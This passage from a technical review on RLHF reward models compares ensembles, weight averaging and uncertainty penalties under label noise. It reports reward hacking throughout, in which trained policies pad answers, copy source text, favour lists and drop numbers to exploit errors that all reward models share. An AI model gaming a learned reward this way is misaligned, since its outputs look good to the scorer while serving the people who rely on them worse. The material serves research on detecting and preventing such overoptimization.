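They also trained policies with PPO at several strengths of the KL penalty. If weakening the penalty lowers the judge's reward, that is a sign of overoptimization. When they cut the KL coefficient from 0.03 to 0.01 on Reddit summaries, using 770-million-parameter members, the judge's reward fell from 1.66 to 1.56 for the ensemble with shared pretraining but rose from 1.85 to 2.04 for the one with separate pretraining.

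The advantage was less consistent elsewhere. With 3-billion-parameter members, the same coefficient of 0.01 and mean scoring, the two ensembles reached almost identical rewards, 2.36 and 2.37. With 220-million-parameter members, both kinds of ensemble overoptimized. On news summaries, both kinds helped only a little. These results may also be too favourable, because the T5 judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members and could share their errors. Evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more reward hacking than evaluation with the T5 judge.

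### Faults that every member rewarded

Even the ensembles with separate pretraining failed in ways that were easy to see. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for habits that policies had picked up during PPO and that were rare in the preference data. They found five, using 770-million-parameter reward models:

- In dialogue, about half of the answers trained against the ensemble were lists, as were about half of those trained against three of its members. In the preference data, the share was about 8%.
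- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest stretch of text that a Reddit summary had in common with its post also doubled.
- News summaries became shorter.
- News summaries left out numbers, which made them less specific and so harder to get wrong.

In each case, the policy trained on the mean of five separately pretrained members showed the same pattern as the policies trained on individual members.

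Length and copying look partly like structural failures. Labelers slightly preferred longer summaries and those that copied more, and PPO greatly amplified both preferences. The lists are harder to explain, since they were equally common among the preferred and rejected responses. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but badly for responses far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The members had different seeds but shared the same architecture, source of pretraining text and preference labels.

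Eisenstein and colleagues therefore reached a more negative conclusion than Coste and colleagues, who had reported that ensembles nearly eliminated overoptimization. One difference is that Coste and colleagues used random label noise. Random noise causes different errors in different members, but people's consistent preferences can bias all the members in the same way.

### How correlated errors limit an ensemble

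The variance and covariance terms in the error formula for weight averaging apply to averaged scores too. When k members' errors all have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, those terms give the mean error a variance of

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Dividing $\sigma^2$ by this variance gives the number of independent members that would do equally well. For five members:

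| Correlation | Share of variance left | Equivalent independent members | Limit with unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 5 | none |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 2.8 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.8, going from five members to fifty only lowers the remaining variance from 0.84 to about 0.80. Five members with a correlation of 0.2 leave far less variance than fifty with a correlation of 0.8. This is the best theoretical reason to spend a budget on a few different members instead of many similar ones.

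Optimizing a policy also favours responses whose scores are too high, so the variance on an average response understates the problem. For best-of-n selection with normally distributed errors centred on zero, Afrin and Shihab prove that the selected response's score overstates its quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$ on average, where $v$ is the variance of the mean error. This bound is proportional to the square root of $v$, so compared with a single member, five members lower it by 40% if their errors have a correlation of 0.2, but by only 8% if the correlation is 0.8.

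Averaging weights or scores does not reduce an error that all the members share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that, as the number of members grows, the quality of a policy optimized for their mean score approaches that of a policy optimized for the average of all the reward models the training procedure could produce. If all the members start from one pretrained model, that average still contains the errors from that model's pretraining, and adding members only brings the policy closer to exploiting those errors fully.

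The same paper shows why a modest shared error can do a lot of harm. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a constant for each prompt, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient. If all members overrate a response by 0.5 points and $\beta$ is 0.1, then relative to a correctly scored response, it becomes about 150 times as likely as it should be. At $\beta = 0.05$, the factor is about 22,000.

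### Why weight averaging needs similar members

Weight averaging has the most difficulty with this argument, because it needs linearly connected members and so cannot combine separately pretrained ones.

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, measured how much diversity there is within one region of the loss surface. They compared image classifiers trained from different random starts with models collected from around a single training run, for example by taking several checkpoints or slightly changing the final weights. The models from one run could be far apart in weight space and still make similar predictions. The networks from different random starts were about equally accurate but disagreed much more.

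The difference was clearest on unfamiliar images. Fort and colleagues trained networks to recognize ten kinds of animals and vehicles, then tested them on photographs of house numbers. They measured disagreement by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all the models make the same prediction. It was 0.384 for independently started networks and at most 0.155 for models sampled from around a single training run. The gap also widened on harder tasks and with more powerful networks.

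Fort and colleagues also varied the starting weights and the order of the data separately, and found that the starting weights contributed more diversity. WARM gives up most of the diversity from starting weights so that averaging will work.

These were small image networks trained from scratch, and checkpoints from one run are probably more alike than reward models fine-tuned separately. Still, the finding agrees with what Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured in language models. Zhai and colleagues' nuclear-norm term for adapters cannot avoid the problem either, because it varies only small updates to one backbone.

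Averaging and separate pretraining can be combined, though. Fort and colleagues found that averaging weights within each run and then combining the predictions of several independent runs gave complementary benefits. A developer could likewise average the weights of several reward models built on one pretrained model, do the same for a second pretrained model, and combine the two scores. This would take two passes per response instead of one.

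### Can members from different developers replace separate pretraining?

Almost nobody can afford to pretrain a language model five times just to get better reward models, which is the obvious objection to Eisenstein and colleagues. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) names this cost as the main limitation of independently trained ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models, but the largest has only 3 billion parameters.

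Developers can avoid the pretraining cost by building reward models on language models that other companies have already released. There is good evidence that the choice of base model matters. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used the models to score every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama models ranked words about freedom and achievement higher than the Gemma models did, and words about love and relationships lower.

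To rule out differences in training, Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both bases with identical preference data and settings, and the gap remained. With about 77,000 preference pairs, it narrowed only during the first third of training. With roughly 100,000 pairs, the gap between Llama and Gemma was small, but reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both.

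Both preferences show that a reward model can have tendencies that come from its base model rather than from the preference labels, though neither preference is an error in itself. Christian and colleagues trained these reward models with LoRA, so the result applies directly to adapter ensembles. Several adapters on Llama would probably all inherit the same tendency, while ensemble members based on Llama and Gemma could at least disagree about it.

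Models from different developers do not necessarily make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even those with different developers and architectures. More accurate base models may therefore make less diverse ensembles.

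Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for correlated errors to nine language model judges from seven model families. On 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, their errors had an average correlation of 0.44, so the nine judges were worth about two independent ones. Their majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge.

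Choosing judges from different families only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors. In Kohli's main test, on whether one sentence follows from another, the average correlation was about 0.44 for judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different families. The three most similar pairs all combined judges from different families. The fact that hard questions are hard for every model seems to explain little of this correlation, because the average fell to 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions of similar difficulty. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about the answer, which may not capture everything that makes a question hard for a language model.

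Language models also make correlated errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

These studies tested general language models, which may share more errors than reward models do. The closest evidence on reward models comes from Afrin and Shihab, who estimated that a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent members. That figure could be too low because they measured errors against another learned judge, and whenever that judge was wrong, its mistake counted as an error shared by all four.

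Training against several models can also fail in practice. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on grade-school mathematics, using the combined judgments of several evaluator models as the reward. This reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, as had happened with a single evaluator.

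## Does weight averaging resist wrong preference labels better?

So far, weight averaging has looked like an ensemble that needs less compute but has two drawbacks. It hides disagreement between the models, and it cannot combine models that were pretrained separately. Ramé and colleagues argue that it also has a major advantage, because averaging the weights of several reward models undoes part of the damage from wrong preference labels, while averaging their scores does not.

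### A quarter of the labels swapped

To test this, they swapped the winner and the loser in 25% of the training pairs, fine-tuned reward models on the altered data, and compared two-member weight averages with two-member ensembles. In the main example, the members had identical settings but saw the data in different orders. The table shows how often the models agreed with the label in four groups of pairs. The ranges, read from graphs, cover the individual members, the weight average and the ensemble.

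| Pairs | Agreement with the label | Averaged weights compared with averaged scores |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs with swapped labels | 45–49% | Lower |
| Training pairs with correct labels | 89–90% | Slightly lower |
| Validation pairs | 77–78% | Similar or slightly higher |
| Unfamiliar pairs | 71–72% | Higher |

Lower numbers are better in the first row. A reward model that had learned only general rules would agree with a swapped label about as often as it misjudges a new pair, which is roughly 23% of the time here. Agreement of 45% or more, over 20 points above that rate, means that the models had memorized many of the wrong labels. Averaging two sets of weights removed at most about four points of this excess.

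Agreement with the swapped labels also varied more between individual training runs than between the two ways of combining them. In eight further pairs of reward models, it ranged from about 32% to 57%. A developer might therefore reduce memorization more by choosing a better run than by averaging two.

The last row matters most, because a policy will write summaries that are not in the training data. On unfamiliar pairs, the averaged model beats the ensemble by less than one percentage point in the main example, though Ramé and colleagues call it "far better". Swapping the labels had lowered accuracy by about five points on the same test set.

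### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning with swapped labels

The gaps were larger when the reward models chose summaries. In best-of-n selection from 1,000 summaries, the largest gain in gold reward over the best single reward model was about 0.35 with clean labels and about 0.6 with swapped labels. When PaLM-L compared the chosen summaries, the weakest alternative won about 38% of its comparisons against six-member WARM with clean labels and about 30% with swapped labels.

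This result shows that combining reward models helps more when labels are bad, which Coste and colleagues also found for full ensembles. It does not separate the effect of averaging weights from that of averaging scores, because the ensemble again had only two members. With two members each, WARM still achieved higher gold reward than the ensemble.

For reinforcement learning with swapped labels, Ramé and colleagues raised the KL coefficient from 0.003 to 0.01. The policy trained on the two-member ensemble overoptimized early and reached a clearly lower gold reward than the one trained on the two-member average. Even so, the best policies reached a gold reward of only about 7, compared with about 10 for clean labels at the same coefficient, although the clean-label runs also lasted longer. Averaging therefore recovered only part of the reward lost to the wrong labels.

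These runs provide less evidence than those with clean labels. The study shows one gold-reward curve per method for them, and the 79.4% win rate comes from the clean-label experiments. Ramé and colleagues also ranked members on unfamiliar test pairs whose labels they had not swapped, so a developer who has only noisy labels could not use such a ranking to avoid the runs that memorized most.

### Why averaging weights might forget wrong labels

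The ensemble members all train on the same wrong labels, so they tend to make the same mistake on a pair whose preference label was swapped, and averaging their scores preserves it. But each member may have stored the mistake in different parameters, so averaging the parameters could weaken it even though they all make it.

Ramé and colleagues support this idea with a simplified model of a two-layer classifier, which they adapted from Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*. A label $y$ is either 1 or −1, and an input consists of $F$ parts, one for each feature. The model rests on these premises:

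- **Orthogonal features.** A vector $z^j$ represents feature $j$, and the vectors are all at right angles. Part $j$ of the input is close to $y\,z^j$, so every feature points to the right label in training.
- **A feature selector.** The first layer either picks up feature $j$ or ignores it. The switch $f^j$ is 1 with probability $p_j$ and 0 otherwise, and each training run draws its own switches.
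- **An optimal linear fit.** The second layer fits the selected features as well as possible. With unlimited training data, its weights are $\omega = \sum_j f^j z^j$.

The score of one model is the product of its two layers:

$$r(x) = \Big(\sum_j f^j z^j\Big)^{\top}\Big(\sum_k f^k x^k\Big) \approx y\sum_j (f^j)^2\,\lVert z^j\rVert^2$$

Terms that mix two features vanish because the vectors are at right angles. The switch is squared because it appears twice, once for each layer, but squaring doesn't change 0 or 1.

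An ensemble multiplies the layers within each model and then averages the results. Over many members, the average of $(f^j)^2$ is $p_j$, so

$$r_{\text{ensemble}}(x) \to y\sum_j p_j\,\lVert z^j\rVert^2.$$

Weight averaging takes the mean of each layer first and multiplies afterwards. Each layer then contributes its own factor of $p_j$:

$$r_{\text{averaged}}(x) \to y\sum_j p_j^2\,\lVert z^j\rVert^2$$

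Suppose 90% of runs learn a general feature and 10% learn a quirk that helps fit some wrong labels. If both features are equally strong, the ensemble gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a ratio of 9 to 1. The averaged model gives them 0.81 and 0.01, a ratio of 81 to 1.

That ratio requires an unlimited number of members. With $M$ members, the expected weight of a feature in the averaged model is

$$p_j^2 + \frac{p_j(1-p_j)}{M},$$

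because the share of members that learned the feature varies by chance around $p_j$. The ratio of expected weights in the same example is then much lower:

| Members | Ensemble | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 6 | 9 to 1 | 33 to 1 |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 43 to 1 |
| Unlimited | 9 to 1 | 81 to 1 |

An example with one swapped pair shows how this could undo memorization. Suppose every member has learned a general feature that favours the truly better response by 1 point. Each has also memorized the wrong label through a feature of its own, which favours the worse response by 3 points. Every member, and therefore the ensemble, scores the worse response 2 points higher. In the averaged model, each memorized feature keeps only $1/M^2$ of its strength, so the $M$ of them together favour the worse response by $3/M$ points. With two members, the averaged model still scores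 the worse response half a point higher, but with six it scores the better one half a point higher.

The same arithmetic explains why the averaged model did slightly worse on correctly labelled training pairs. Members also memorize correct labels on hard pairs, and averaging weakens this memorization.

### Shortcuts that every run learns

The squared weights favour features the runs have in common, whether or not they are good. Suppose every run learns to reward length, but only half learn to check whether a summary is accurate. The ensemble then weights length twice as heavily as accuracy, while the weight-averaged model, in the limit of many members, weights it four times as heavily.

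This can change which response scores higher. If one summary is ahead by 3 units of accuracy and the other by 1 unit of length, the ensemble scores the more accurate one higher, by 1.5 to 1, while the averaged model scores the longer one higher, by 1 to 0.75.

Ramé and colleagues concede only that WARM would probably rely on length if all the runs did. Their formula implies a worse problem: length would gain influence relative to every feature that only some runs had learned.

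In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) tested a version of this on real networks. They fine-tuned BERT models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and planted artificial shortcuts in part of the training data. One shortcut was a special token that revealed the label, and another was the order of two tokens. They trained each model until it correctly classified more than 95% of the reviews with its shortcut.

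When two models had learned different shortcuts, a model halfway between them lost both and kept its accuracy on ordinary reviews. Averaging six models reduced accuracy on the shortcuts to about chance, and accuracy on ordinary reviews was higher than for the individual models. Zaman and colleagues then gave two models one shared shortcut and one separate shortcut each. The averaged model lost the separate shortcuts but kept the shared one, with only a small drop in accuracy on it.

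These results support both parts of the prediction. Zaman and colleagues also found that different networks tend to store shared knowledge in similar weights and unshared knowledge in different ones, as the explanation requires. But they created the different shortcuts by giving each model different training data. WARM's members all train on the same preference data, so a pattern in the labels is more likely to be a shared shortcut than a separate one.

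### How far the premises fit a deep network

The theory's least realistic premise is unlimited training data. Reward models memorize wrong labels because they train repeatedly on the same limited set of pairs and have enough parameters to fit the errors. With unlimited data, memorizing would not help. Lin and colleagues say that fitting label noise plays no part in their theory for this reason, so Ramé and colleagues are using the theory to explain something it leaves out. The squared weights may still describe how two layers combine, but extending that description to wrong labels is an analogy.

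The size of the effect is also doubtful. Lin and colleagues expand a two-layer network around its pretrained weights, which splits its output into a fixed part, a part that is linear in the fine-tuning changes, and a part that multiplies one layer's changes by the other's. Averaging weights and averaging scores give identical results for the first two parts. Only the third part is squared, and it is small when fine-tuning changes the weights only a little.

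If the product accounts for a share $s$ of a feature's effect, the averaged model gives the feature a weight of

$$(1-s)\,p_j + s\,p_j^2.$$

With $s = 0.1$ (an invented value), the ratio between the general feature and the quirk would rise only from 9:1 to 9.8:1. That fits the small gaps on unfamiliar pairs much better than 81:1 does. WARM's members have to stay close together for averaging to work at all, but the closer they are, the smaller this advantage becomes.

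Ramé and colleagues suggest that the square would become $p_j^L$ in a network with $L$ layers. Taken literally, this overstates how much averaging weakens features. In a 24-layer network, a feature that 90% of runs had learned would keep about 8% of its strength. An averaged model that lost so much could hardly match an ensemble to within a fraction of a percentage point, as WARM did with clean labels.

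### What Lin and colleagues concluded from the same model

Lin and colleagues built the model to explain why combining models helps under distribution shift, and their main results credit ordinary ensembles with much of the benefit. They distinguish reliable features, such as an animal's shape, from spurious ones, such as the background in the photograph. Suppose two classifiers see a dog with brown fur standing on grass. One has learned that grass means cow, and the other that brown fur means camel:

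| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that relies on background | 0.4 | **0.6** | 0 |
| Classifier that relies on fur | 0.4 | 0 | **0.6** |
| Mean of the two | **0.4** | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both classifiers are wrong, but their mean is right, because the spurious features favor different answers while the shape favors the correct answer in both. Averaging helps because the classifiers use many different spurious features, so each feature has less influence on the result.

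They checked this on images of digits surrounded by 32 coloured patches, each of which predicted the digit in training. They then gave each patch an 80% chance of taking a random colour. A single network got 49.3% of the digits right, while an ensemble of 16 got 64.9%. When all the patches in an image had the same colour, so that there was only one spurious feature to learn, the single network got 27.9% and the ensemble got 27.8%.

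These ensembles averaged scores, so errors that differ between runs can be reduced without averaging weights. Ramé and colleagues' claim that ensembles don't improve robustness to label noise is therefore too strong. An ensemble may repeat the wrong labels in its training data and still do better than its members on new responses.

In Lin and colleagues' model, weight averaging and ensembling differ only when the members share features. For two members, a shared feature counts twice as much as an unshared one in the ensemble and four times as much in the averaged model. Averaging weights is therefore better if the shared features are mostly reliable. In a simulation where two models shared four of their five reliable features but only one of their 20 spurious ones, the averaged model got 99.9% right and the ensemble 98.9%.

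Lin and colleagues conjecture that real models share features in this way, because there are few reliable features and many spurious ones. Their experiment with an image model gave this some support. Averaging weights beat averaging scores on variants of the dataset used for fine-tuning, where they expected shared reliable features, but had no advantage on unrelated image tasks, where they expected few such features. For reward models, length is an exception to the conjecture, because it is spurious and most runs learn it.

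### Random mistakes and consistent ones

Swapping labels at random produces the kind of error that averaging handles best. Suppose careful labelers would prefer the shorter of two answers 60% of the time. If a random quarter of the labels are swapped, the shorter answer wins

$$0.75\times 0.6 + 0.25\times 0.4 = 55\%$$

of comparisons. The margin shrinks, but the better answer still wins, and with enough data a reward model will learn the right order. If labelers instead pick the longer answer in a quarter of cases without reading either, the shorter one wins only

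$$0.75\times 0.6 + 0.25\times 0 = 45\%.$$

When the preference order is reversed, more data makes the reward model favor the wrong answer more strongly. Every training run learns the same wrong rule, so averaging their weights or scores doesn't remove the error.

Annotators can also make consistent errors based on an answer's source. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) gives the example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's, regardless of quality.

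Some consistent errors do less harm. In simulations, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) concentrated wrong labels along a feature unrelated to true quality. When the features followed a bell curve, these errors had about the same effect as random errors. The paper treats skewed features as a separate, harder case.

WARM's experiments could not have revealed consistent labeling errors, because PaLM-L supplied the original labels and also judged the results. If PaLM-L overrates a certain style, the reward models learn to overrate it too and are marked correct for doing so.

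Even random errors are rarely spread evenly in practice. Aouad and colleagues drew noisy labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, which makes mistakes most likely when two responses are nearly equal. In their data, 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from the noise-free ones, and they suspect that averaging out such noise takes more comparisons.

Ramé and colleagues swapped the labels on obvious pairs as often as on close ones. A wrong label on an obvious pair contradicts most of what a reward model has learned, so the model can fit it only by memorizing that pair. The test therefore favours weight averaging, which works by undoing memorization. Obvious mistakes are also the easiest to correct in other ways. In simulations, the method in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* found and reversed 27% to 85% of the wrong labels, doing better when the mistakes were clearer, and 98%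 to 99% of its corrections were right. No method could undo mistakes on close calls.

### Conservative scoring as the missing comparison

Ramé and colleagues compared weight averaging only with mean scoring, so they left open whether averaging weights resists label noise better than taking the minimum or the lower confidence bound. Coste and colleagues had found that, at the same 25% noise level, conservative scoring prevented a decline in best-of-n performance, while mean scoring did not.

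Suppose five members score a response correctly except that one has memorized a quirk, which shifts its score by 4 points. In the simplified model, the combined score is then wrong by:

| Error of one member | Mean scoring | Averaged weights | Minimum scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points too high | +0.8 | +0.16 | 0 |
| 4 points too low | −0.8 | −0.16 | −4 |

Minimum scoring removes the overestimate completely but keeps the whole underestimate. Training pushes a policy toward responses with high scores, so overestimates are the greater danger. An ensemble with minimum scoring could therefore be more robust than averaged weights.

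### Later work on merging and on noisy labels

More recent work on merging gives weight averaging only indirect support. *Merge and Guide* (2025) merged value models, which estimate a response's reward while a language model is still writing it. The merged models nearly matched ensembles of the same models, and in one case the ensemble was slightly better. This agrees with the clean-label results for WARM and does not suggest that averaging weights is better in general.

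*UMM-RM* (2025) applies weight averaging inside a single reward model. It trains several parallel subnetworks, called experts, and then merges them into one ordinary layer by a weighted average. The merged model resisted overoptimization better than a conventional reward model. The paper suggests that merging may reduce the influence of spurious features that only one expert learned. Ramé and colleagues give the same explanation for averaging whole models.

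Most research on noisy preference labels instead tries to identify the wrong labels during training. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) begins by estimating how many labels in public datasets are suspect. An automatic tool flagged 1.4% to 6.1% of the labels in three datasets, but 39% in Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers and 48% in SHP. A flag doesn't prove that a label is wrong, and a figure near 50% may reflect flaws in the tool as much as in the labels. Still, the spread suggests that a single noise level such as 25% represents few real datasets well.

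SelectiveRM compares each label with those of similar responses and leaves out the fixed share of examples that fit worst. On three datasets with added label errors, it predicted the correct labels better than ordinary training and had lower squared error than 15 other methods for handling noise. On the safety dataset, squared error fell from 0.089 to 0.057. The comparison did not include weight averaging or an ordinary reward model ensemble, so it does not show which approach a developer should prefer. A developer could also combine SelectiveRM with either one by filtering the labels before training the member models.

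*CleanRM* (2026) uses a small number of trusted labels to estimate how likely each other label is to be wrong. It argues that a single error rate for a whole dataset misses the differences between ambiguous and clear pairs. Trusted labels can also help detect consistent errors, if the people who supply them do not share the bias. SelectiveRM has no such outside check, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when wrong labels follow a pattern that looks like a real preference. A consistent preference for longer answers is one such pattern.

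## Does disagreement among cheap members reveal bad rewards?

Minimum scoring and the lower confidence bound protect the policy only if the members disagree where their average score is too high. If the members all give a bad response the same high score, the policy receives the full inflated reward. The policy also learns to avoid good responses on which the members disagree. A weight-averaged model has no members to compare, so the question applies only to adapters, heads and full ensembles.

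For the lower confidence bound, the requirement is easy to write down. If $q$ is the true quality of a response, $\bar r$ the members' mean score and $u$ their standard deviation, the bound stays at or below true quality whenever

$$\bar r - q \le \lambda u.$$

If all the members give the same score, $u$ is zero, and the inequality fails for every response they overrate. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), which penalizes uncertain actions in reinforcement learning, assumes a similar condition, that some function of the uncertainty bounds the error in the reward. Whether real reward models meet this condition has to be tested.

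### Why calibration and accuracy are not enough

An ensemble can be both accurate and well calibrated while its members agree on its worst errors.

In this invented example, three members judge 100 pairs. Their mean confidence in the answer they prefer is 80% on every pair.

| Pairs | Number | Confidence of the three members | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual topic | 80 | 70%, 80%, 90% | 72 |
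| One answer padded | 20 | 80%, 80%, 80% | 8 |

The ensemble is 80% accurate on the 100 pairs and perfectly calibrated. But it is wrong on most of the padded pairs, where its members agree completely. A penalty on disagreement would lower scores only on the unusual topics, where the ensemble is most reliable.

Training a policy makes this worse. If the policy learns to pad its answers until 90 of every 100 pairs contain a padded one, accuracy falls to 45% while confidence stays at 80%. Good calibration on a fixed test set is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on the responses a policy will produce later.

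Afrin and Shihab express the same separation in a formula. Suppose each member's error is a shared part $c$ plus an independent part $d_i$ of its own. With $k$ members, the variance of the mean error and the expected disagreement $D$ (the variance of the members' scores for one response) are

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(d)}{k}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{k-1}{k}\operatorname{Var}(d).$$

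Expected disagreement does not depend on the error that members share. Suppose four members have a shared error variance of 1 and an individual error variance of 0.1. Their mean error has a variance of 1.025, and their expected disagreement is 0.075. If we swap the two variances, the mean error's variance falls to 0.35 and the disagreement rises to 0.75. The second ensemble is far safer to optimize against because its mean error varies less, even though its members disagree ten times as much.

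Afrin and Shihab also tested several rules for combining the scores of five separate reward models to pick the best of 32 answers to each grade-school mathematics problem. The chosen answer was correct for 13 of 120 problems with minimum scoring, 13 with a penalty on disagreement and 12 with the plain mean. The small language model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the test could hardly have detected a modest benefit.

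### Offsets that look like disagreement

The standard deviation of the members' rewards can be used to test whether disagreement predicts error only if it measures disagreement. The members' arbitrary offsets can prevent this. For example, if two members' rewards differ only by a nonzero constant, they rank all responses the same way, but their standard deviation is above zero for every response.

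A constant standard deviation would do little harm, since subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change the ranking. Different offsets become a problem when members also disagree in ways the offsets don't explain. In the next example, the second member's zero point is 4 points higher than the first's. With two members, the standard deviation is half the gap between their scores.

| Response | Raw scores | Raw standard deviation | Recentred scores | Recentred standard deviation |
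|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 5 | 2 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| B | 3, 5 | 1 | 3, 1 | 1 |
| C | 1, 7 | 3 | 1, 3 | 1 |

The members agree about A and disagree equally about B and C. In the raw scores, however, B looks the most certain and C the least. A lower confidence bound would therefore penalize A more than B, even though it is meant to penalize disagreement.

*RewardUQ* describes centring as a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. Its ensembles add this term to each member's loss:

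$$\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big(r(x,y_w)+r(x,y_l)\big)^2$$

If a member scores the two responses in a pair at 5 and 3, the scores sum to 8 and the term is large. Scores of 1 and −1 keep the same gap but bring the term to zero. Because the term applies to each pair separately, it also discourages offsets that affect only some prompts, which subtracting each member's overall average would miss. For example, a member might score every answer to a medical question 2 points too high. This doesn't change how it ranks those answers, but it inflates the measured disagreement, as Afrin and Shihab show.

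However, the term is not always necessary. In the *RewardUQ* search over settings for small heads, the term's best strength was zero for three of ten backbones. All three used anchoring, which may have kept the offsets small.

Another solution is to measure how much members disagree about the difference between two responses' rewards, or about the probability that one response beats the other, because offsets cancel in both cases.

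### A weak link between disagreement and error

Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving measured disagreement between members' predicted probabilities in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, so reward offsets cannot explain their disappointing results. Their members were also more independent than adapters or heads, since each was a separate, fully fine-tuned copy of one pretrained model. Each had its own randomly initialized final layer and was trained on a random half of the comparisons, with double weight on each comparison.

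The experiments used human comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, and models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The ensemble's probabilities were well calibrated, and calibration improved with larger models and more data.

They first tested whether disagreement could identify comparisons worth labelling. An algorithm repeatedly drew 16 comparisons and requested the human label for one, until it had 4,096 labels. Choosing the comparison with the most disagreement, or the one where the model was least confident, worked no better than choosing at random. Choosing by low confidence may have failed because people disagree about many such pairs, so one more label adds little information.

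This test alone could not show that the disagreement was uninformative, because the comparisons may all have been about equally useful, in which case no selection method could have won. Gleave and Irving therefore trained a reward model on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth. They drew labels from those probabilities, trained new ensembles on part of the data, and measured how far each ensemble's probabilities were from the first model's.

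The rank correlation between disagreement and this error ranged from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42. At 0.36, disagreement is better than nothing but would be a poor safeguard. If the two quantities follow a joint normal distribution after suitable rescaling, only about a quarter of the responses with the worst tenth of errors would also be in the top tenth for disagreement, and about another quarter would have below-median disagreement.

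Gleave and Irving suspected that shared pretraining limits how much ensemble members differ. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the model stays close to its pretrained state, but members that all stay close to the same state have little room to differ. They did not train members with separate pretraining, so this remained a conjecture, although later results from Eisenstein and colleagues fit it well. In Gleave and Irving's experiments, resampling the data made no significant difference. Extrapolating from their curves, they thought that thousands of members might be enough, which would be practical only if each member needed very little compute.

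The result is limited evidence about reward hacking. The errors occurred on ordinary summaries, but a policy in training produces stranger ones, and members might disagree more about those. The labelling test may also understate how useful disagreement is, because the algorithm could choose only from a fixed pool. Sun and colleagues, who chose among new responses from a policy, found some benefit from disagreement among adapters, though they combined it with a second filter.

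### Would open-ended tasks behave differently?

Ahmed and colleagues suggest that their results differ from this negative one because the tasks differ. Their AlpacaFarm instructions are more open-ended than summarization, so more of the model's error may come from gaps in its knowledge, which an ensemble can detect. Gleave and Irving had already listed the narrowness of summarization as a limitation and proposed testing a broader range of tasks.

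The suggestion is plausible but rests on little evidence. Elsewhere in the paper, Ahmed and colleagues describe the dataset as mostly closed questions with a well-defined answer, such as how many planets are in the solar system, along with some open questions. They also did not measure whether their three heads disagreed more on responses the reward model got wrong.

They checked calibration and found that, with minimum scoring, the multi-head model was right more often than its probabilities implied when it was very confident. They interpreted this underconfidence as a sign that pessimism is a useful regularizer. The result shows that minimum scoring is cautious on average, but the ensemble's members can still all overrate the same padded answer.

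### Four kinds of uncertainty estimate compared

The broadest comparison of cheap uncertainty estimates is *RewardUQ*. It covers four methods:

| Method | Source of the uncertainty estimate |
|---|---|
| Small heads | 20 two-layer networks, 128 units per layer, on a frozen backbone |
| Adapters | 8 LoRA adapters of rank 16, each with its own scoring layer |
| Dropout | 20 passes through the last layer of one model, each with different features switched off |
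| Bayesian linear head | A formula applied to one linear head on a frozen backbone |

The dropout method fine-tunes a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The reward for a response is how much more likely fine-tuning has made it. The method computes this reward 20 times, each time switching off a random 1% to 10% of the final features, which changes the reward slightly. It uses the spread of the 20 results as the uncertainty.

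Each method started from two families of models, Qwen3 and Skywork-Reward-V2. Qwen3 is Alibaba's general-purpose family, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Skywork-Reward-V2 consists of Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters that had already gone through extensive reward training. Adapters and dropout needed more computation, so the researchers ran them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. They trained on three preference datasets with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested on RewardBench.

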